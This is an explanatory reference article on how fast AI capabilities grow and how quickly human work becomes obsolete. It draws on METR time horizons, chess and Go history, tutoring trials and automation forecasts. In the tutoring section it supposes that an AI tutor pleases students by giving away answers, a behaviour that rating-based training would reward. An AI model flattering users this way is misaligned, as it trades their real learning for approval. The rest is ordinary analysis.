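The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last figure comes from The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

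| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

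The recent figures are rough. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. It warned that version 1.1's results above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly affected the horizons' growth rate.

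Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared results from tests outside software. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. According to METR (2026), horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, and the horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

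The result for screen use does not fit the verifier's law well. Software can easily check whether an agent has booked the right flight or filled in the right form, so if checkability alone decided the order, models should have become good at this early. Pre-training may have helped less with reading a screen and clicking in the right place, because people rarely write down where they move the mouse. The low figure for making coffee fits the idea that physical work comes late, but it covers only one task.

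### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Its two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people reviewed the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November update included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can clear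 METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Either way, models seem to be improving at judgement too, from a lower starting point.

OpenAI's own records show a similar pattern. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

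Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records show how misleading the benchmark horizons are. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's results to the best models of September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

A model can have an 80% time horizon of only 12 minutes and still complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. With $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, METR's formula gives an 80% chance of success at 12 minutes and 44% at three hours. Success on real work may fall slowly with task length because much of the difficulty is unrelated to length. For example, an agent can fail a ten-minute job because nobody told it which version of a file to use.

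Naam's ratio probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Some of the tasks people give an agent may be impossible as stated, an objection he discusses. If 15% are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon becomes very short however capable it is. Still, impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### Eight kinds of work

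The table applies these factors to eight kinds of work. The columns on checking, waiting and practice contain judgements. The last column shows whether the entry beside it rests on measured results or is an inference from those judgements.

| Work | How to check it | Wait for a result | Practice available | Where models stand | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation | Timer and correctness test | Seconds | Almost unlimited | Beat the top competition entry on one task, roughly level on another | Evidence |
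| Theorem proving | Proof checker | Seconds to hours | Large, once problems are in Lean | Past the best people on some famous problems | Evidence |
| Software maintenance | Tests, which can miss bad design | Minutes for bugs, months for design | Large for bugs, small for design | Strong on self-contained tasks, unreliable in complex systems | Evidence, partly from one company |
| Medical advice | Doctors' ratings, patients' recovery | Minutes for ratings, up to years for recovery | Simulated patients | Ahead of generalists on written cases | Evidence |
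| Persuasion | Whether people change their minds | Minutes | Large, with paid participants | Ahead of ordinary people | Evidence |
| Company strategy | Profit, with a lot of luck | Years | Very little | Behind good executives | Inference |
| Laboratory science | Experiments | Days to years | Limited by equipment | Useful for analysis, slow to improve at the bench | Inference |
| Manual trades | Inspection | Minutes to days | Slow outside simulation | Far behind skilled workers | Inference, with one result on coffee |

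Persuasion is affected fairly early for a task with no right answer, because researchers can find out within minutes whether someone has changed their mind and can repeat this with thousands of people. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt expected in 2023 that finetuning would soon make models good at writing persuasive arguments for an audience whose reactions the developer had plenty of data on, but not at building a profitable company.

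Software maintenance and medical advice each combine several kinds of work. A bug fix either passes the tests or doesn't, but a bad design may not cause trouble until someone tries to extend the program a year later. A doctor's advice depends on diagnosis, which models do well from written cases, and on physical examination, which they can't do. If these are the right factors, AI will take over parts of most jobs long before it takes over any one job completely.

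### Cotton-Barratt's forecast

Cotton-Barratt also made predictions about whole occupations, expecting expert advice, management and perhaps software development to be automated first. He thought research would be harder to automate, as would "executive capacity", the ability to decide how the world should be different and carry out a plan to change it. He compared language models to a large staff of knowledgeable people who are all a bit drunk. They can follow a playbook, but there isn't one for the most important research and executive work.

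He was right about software. He expected models to reach and then pass human level there relatively early because success is so easy to measure, and by the second half of 2025 they had matched the best people in programming contests. OpenAI's failures on complex inference code also fit his reasoning, because tests measure success less well in a large system with many dependencies.

For expert advice, the forecast looks right about the quality of the answers and too optimistic about how easily people would benefit from them. He thought major applications were very likely without any fundamental advance in the models. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results:

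| Trial | What students got | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to a tutor within the course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

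Google DeepMind ran the first trial, described in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. The effect of 0.26 standard deviations exceeded a typical year's progress and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most. Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same university course and found a drop that would move a student in the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

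None of these figures compares the AI with a human tutor, so they don't show which is better. They do suggest that good teaching takes more than good answers. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, which may have kept students working. A tutor that gives away answers can please students but leave them worse prepared for an exam, and training on students' immediate ratings would reward this. That may be what went wrong at the university, though other explanations are possible.

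There is much less evidence about management. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Later that year, newer models with better tools and fixed procedures mostly avoided losses. This supports Cotton-Barratt's view that management needs reliability, which scaffolding can partly supply. But a shop with a few products and a daily balance is among the easiest things to manage, and the models in that experiment are now a year old. It is too early to say that management was affected before research.

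People still do most executive work, as he predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The reason may be caution as well as the models' limits, since a company can keep such decisions for people even if a model would make them well.

AI affected parts of research earlier than he expected. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported having an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic had estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. Models had also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

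Some research tasks, such as proving a stated theorem or making a training run more efficient, have results that can be readily checked, but choosing a worthwhile question does not. Cotton-Barratt worried about how a model could identify the better of two lines of thought, and thought this might require slow feedback from the real world. In mathematics, Lean provided feedback in seconds. In AI research, much of the feedback comes from experiments run on computers.

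He had also described how a model could get around the lack of a playbook by reasoning entirely in words. People may get their best ideas without putting every step into words, but such a model could still transform research even if it took a hundred times as much work. Reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length in writing, and falling prices made this affordable.

AI research has further advantages that most sciences lack. The companies that build the models have records of past experiments, computers to run new ones, and a strong reason to automate the work. A biology laboratory that automated its research would still have to wait for cells to grow.

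Cotton-Barratt expected teams of people and AI to do research before AI could do it alone. Alpöge worked this way with Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. In 2023, Cotton-Barratt guessed that nearly full automation of research and executive work was 5 to 15 years away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, slightly before the start of that range, but people would still supervise it.

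## How fast does human performance become obsolete once it is passed?

A machine can make human performance obsolete in three ways, which may happen decades apart. In a *defeat*, the best unaided person loses to the machine. In *redundancy*, a person working with the machine no longer does better than the machine alone. In *abandonment*, people stop doing the work. Chess and Go are useful cases because they have long records from before and after machines beat the best players.

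| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat | 1997 in a match, about 2006 by rating | 2016 or 2017 |
| Redundancy | Between about 2008 and 2014 at tournament speed, later with days per move | About 2017, by inference |
| Abandonment | Has not happened | Has not happened |

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't settle which was stronger. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he tied two matches against commercial programs as late as 2003. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the point at which programs passed the best human players in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The comparison is rough because Rybka's rating came mostly from games against other programs.

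In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each used a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He thinks the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Human-computer teams dominated even the strongest computers playing alone, and two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good process for using computers could matter more than skill at chess.

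These teams were probably strongest, relative to computers alone, between 2005 and 2008, though their lead may have been small. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan used a later program to evaluate 850 team performances from those years and about as many by computers. Teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's top moves, but they did slightly worse than computers when he ranked performances by the size of their errors. The ranking by error size is a little unfair to the teams, because many of the computers with small errors had more time per game.

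People disagree about when human-computer chess teams lost their advantage. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, suggests that people had stopped adding anything in ninety-minute games by 2013 or 2014, but still helped when they had a day per move. A person could notice where two programs disagreed and have them search deeper. As programs improved, serious disagreements became harder to find, and it became harder to tell which program to trust. However, *centaurs of vibe coding* describes how a team of four people and several computers won a 2014 tournament that also included programs playing alone. In a comment reposted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), the writer Gwern says the era of useful teams lasted "barely a decade". According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024),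 human help had made no sense for years by 2024, and a program had replaced people in choosing between chess engines.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, shows how he used to win by preparing moves whose strength the engines of the time couldn't detect. He won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. According to an article quoted on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws, and Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that the ten wins all resulted from one player's death. Whatever a person still adds is almost never enough to win. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, though, since two perfect players would probably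 draw every game too.

*Superhuman intelligence already exists* points out that more people play chess than ever, and that the human world championship has a larger audience. Correspondence chess may be an exception, because its organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players for the 34th final and started it with 15. Chess spectators want a contest between people, so a stronger machine is no substitute. Most paid work is different, and few people would pay an accountant more because a human did the sums.

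### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match that ended on March 15, 2016, although people had thought Go was safe from machines for at least another decade, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the defeat of the best human player to 2017 because AlphaGo Zero beat the May version 89–11. If the May version could win even slightly more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should have been able to win more than half of its games against him.

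Gwern estimates that human-computer teams in Go had an advantage over the program alone for "a year at best". He thinks a strong player might have caught the misjudgement that led to AlphaGo's only loss in its match with Lee Sedol, but that by the Ke Jie match, people would only have made the program worse. No major team tournament tested this, so his estimate is an inference.

A machine can be far stronger than people on average and still make occasional mistakes that they would catch, so a person might still have been useful for checking a Go program's moves. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found with another program. He slowly surrounded a large group of stones, which a competent human opponent would have noticed.

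### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measured how long machines took to get from beginner level to the top human level in several tasks. Besides chess and Go, the table covers English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in English draughts*, 2020), StarCraft (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) and ImageNet (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

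| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33–38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |
| Sorting photographs into categories | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Most of the beginner dates are rough, and "top" doesn't always mean the best person. In the strategy video game StarCraft, DeepMind's program beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship series. In photo sorting, the top human was one researcher who had practised the categories, and the beginners were five first-time participants. Nobody spends years training to sort photographs, so the best human score is probably closer to a beginner's than it is in chess.

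Language models have crossed the human range quickly in programming contests. In early 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor, and by the second half of 2025 models matched the best. This took less than four years, compared with decades for board games. Training on human text and code gave the models a head start, and their developers had far more money and computing power than the people who wrote early chess programs.

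### Did progress slow near human level?

Chess engines show what progress looks like without the slowdown that Cotton-Barratt predicts near peak human performance, because the prediction doesn't apply to them. Engine ratings rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3558 in 2020, or 47 points a year. The 1957 rating is poorly sourced. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1631 for 1984, and starting from there, the rate up to 2006 was 58 points a year. Progress after 2006 was slightly faster or slightly slower than before, depending on the starting point, with no sharp break in either case. An engine rated 3558 would be expected to take about 98% of the points against the best human player in history.

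One of the steepest rises in language models' scores was on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

However, a percentage can't show what happens above human level. The problems came from mathematicians who knew the answers, so a perfect score would only match the best person on each question. Scores must also level off near 100%, even if the models keep improving. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% raises a score by ten points, but halving it from 2% to 1% raises it by only one. *performance trends in ai* (2017) originally described progress in image recognition as slowing, then corrected this for the same reason. Progress had been roughly steady when measured by the logarithm of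 the error rate, apart from a jump in 2012.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this limit by combining many benchmarks on one scale and adding harder ones over time. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. There is no sign of a slowdown. One model is too little evidence of an acceleration, although GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its score a week later.

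The index doesn't mark human level, though, so it can't show whether the trend changes slope there. Models passed people at different times in different subjects, and an average over many subjects could hide a change in each of them. The index also covers only work that has a benchmark.

The forecast is also hard to test because developers had moved on to reinforcement learning by the time models reached the top human level in mathematics and programming. Nobody knows how good a base model would have become if developers had kept scaling up imitation alone. Cotton-Barratt's guess that whatever replaced imitation would be a bit slower looks wrong on benchmarks, but it is less clear whether it is wrong for work without a checker. A good test would need separate scores for base models and a scale that marks the level of the best people and extends beyond it.

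### When a person helps the machine

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on human-AI teams across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

It mattered a great deal which of them was better to begin with. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

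| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could also tell when to ignore the AI, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Similarly, in chess, people stopped being useful once they could no longer tell which program to trust.

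Most of the experiments tested decisions, such as classifying an image. Teams did relatively better at creating things, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The studies date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of the progress described in this reference.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), a later trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, found a similar result in medicine. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful prompts for the model, but the doctors had no training in using it, so training might have brought those with access closer to GPT-4's own score.

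Humans and software can work well together when the labour is divided sensibly. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, software sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. This found 29% more cancers than the usual two readings, with 44% less reading work. No group relied on software alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists were needed.

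### What people learn from stronger machines

People might delay becoming obsolete by learning from the machine. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. KataGo, a superhuman program, estimated the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move it rated best. If these were 55% and 60%, the player's move scored 95 out of 100. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

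To check whether Go players had simply memorised KataGo's moves, Shin and colleagues left out the 40% of moves that matched the program's first choice, and still found an improvement. They also found an improvement after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the data.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive Go player, argues that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. Players learn local sequences for each corner, and the corners hardly affect each other early on, so a whole board can be new even though both players know every part of it by heart. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves, and earlier work by some of the same researchers had found no improvement after move 60. According to the essay, the later moves usually decide the game.

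This objection seems strong. Professionals improved their openings, but they probably don't understand the rest of the game much better. AI probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the burst of change in openings was brief, and modest by historical standards.

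*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the opening and measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other. It finds that this dependence has increased in professionals' games, bringing them closer to those of engines. But the change began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AI can't easily explain all of it. People also still make more mistakes as fights accumulate, while engines seem to keep their error rates low, and nothing people have learned has made them competitive with the machines again.

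### Why use lags behind ability

Even a very capable machine can be expensive to rely on. Suppose a person writes a report for $100 and a model writes one for $1, but every bad report that reaches a client costs the firm $2,000. A person can check the model's report for $40 and rewrite a bad one for $100. If people never make mistakes, these are the average costs per report:

| Model's error rate | Person writes it | Model writes it, person checks | Model alone |
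|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $51 | $201 |
| 2% | $100 | $43 | $41 |
| 0.5% | $100 | $41.50 | $11 |

At a 10% error rate, the person is still useful as a checker. Once the rate falls to just above 2%, the firm's cheapest option is to go without one. If a bad report cost $100,000, as it might in medicine or law, the rate would have to fall to about 0.04% first. Reliability can therefore improve for years without affecting the person's job, until one more small improvement eliminates it. A 2013 Marginal Revolution post describes a hypothetical person who helps a program read medical scans and adds real value for thirteen years, then one day adds none.

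Having a person check a machine's work saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial shows that reviewing and correcting a machine's work can cancel out the time it saves.

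Radiology shows how long the delay can be. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 Works in Progress magazine reported that US programmes were offering a record number of radiology training places. Reading scans is only part of the job, and software that does well on a test may do worse on scans from another hospital. Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility for a missed tumour.

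### Software

Programmers have moved much faster. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026, Infobae reported that October (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Engineers there increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, the company's daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times the 2024 level.

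The amount of code written is much easier to measure than progress. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, far less than 45 times. Schulman told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive. The work slows wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself well.

People at Anthropic have largely abandoned writing code by hand, but they aren't redundant, because they still choose the work and judge the results. In chess, people became redundant but kept playing. The three kinds of obsolescence therefore don't have to come in a fixed order. A company will stop paying people to type code as soon as a cheaper method is good enough, even if that method still needs a person to supervise it.

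The change may already be affecting who wants to become a programmer. In *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026), Business Standard reported that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12% in a year. Over two years it fell by 18%, and graduate enrolment fell by 27%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in 2026. Students are responding to the jobs they expect to find, so these figures don't measure how many jobs AI has replaced. Graduate programmes also depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers can fall for other reasons.

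Employment data give some support to the students' fears. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that the number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. This fits a shift from writing code to reviewing it, which takes experience, but technology companies were also cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. If companies stop hiring beginners, they may later run short of people able to review a machine's code.

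### Forecasts of general automation

Anthropic gave one of the earliest dates. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Models have since proved theorems that would make a mathematician famous, but they still can't do open-ended research well, so the forecast looks too early for most disciplines. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), the company reported that 91% of staff who responded to a survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. One such discovery would require much less capability than general automation.

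The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Some of the disagreement comes from the questions. A forecast for "every occupation" depends on the last one AI masters, while a Nobel-level discovery could come from the field where AI is strongest. Wording has a large effect even when the questions are nearly the same. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an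 occupation is made up of tasks.

The June panel answered in April and May, before that autumn's proofs, which came much sooner than forecasters had expected. This is a reason to expect general automation before 2047. But success on hard, well-defined problems has often had less effect than people predicted, which is a reason to expect general automation later than the companies do. Millidge told Patel that this could continue, with AI becoming extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark but not at the rest of their work. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some ability that carries over to new tasks.

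All these forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, and employers may take longer to use them. Hinton's deadline for radiologists has passed without the jobs disappearing. But Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to Claude before it could do the whole job.
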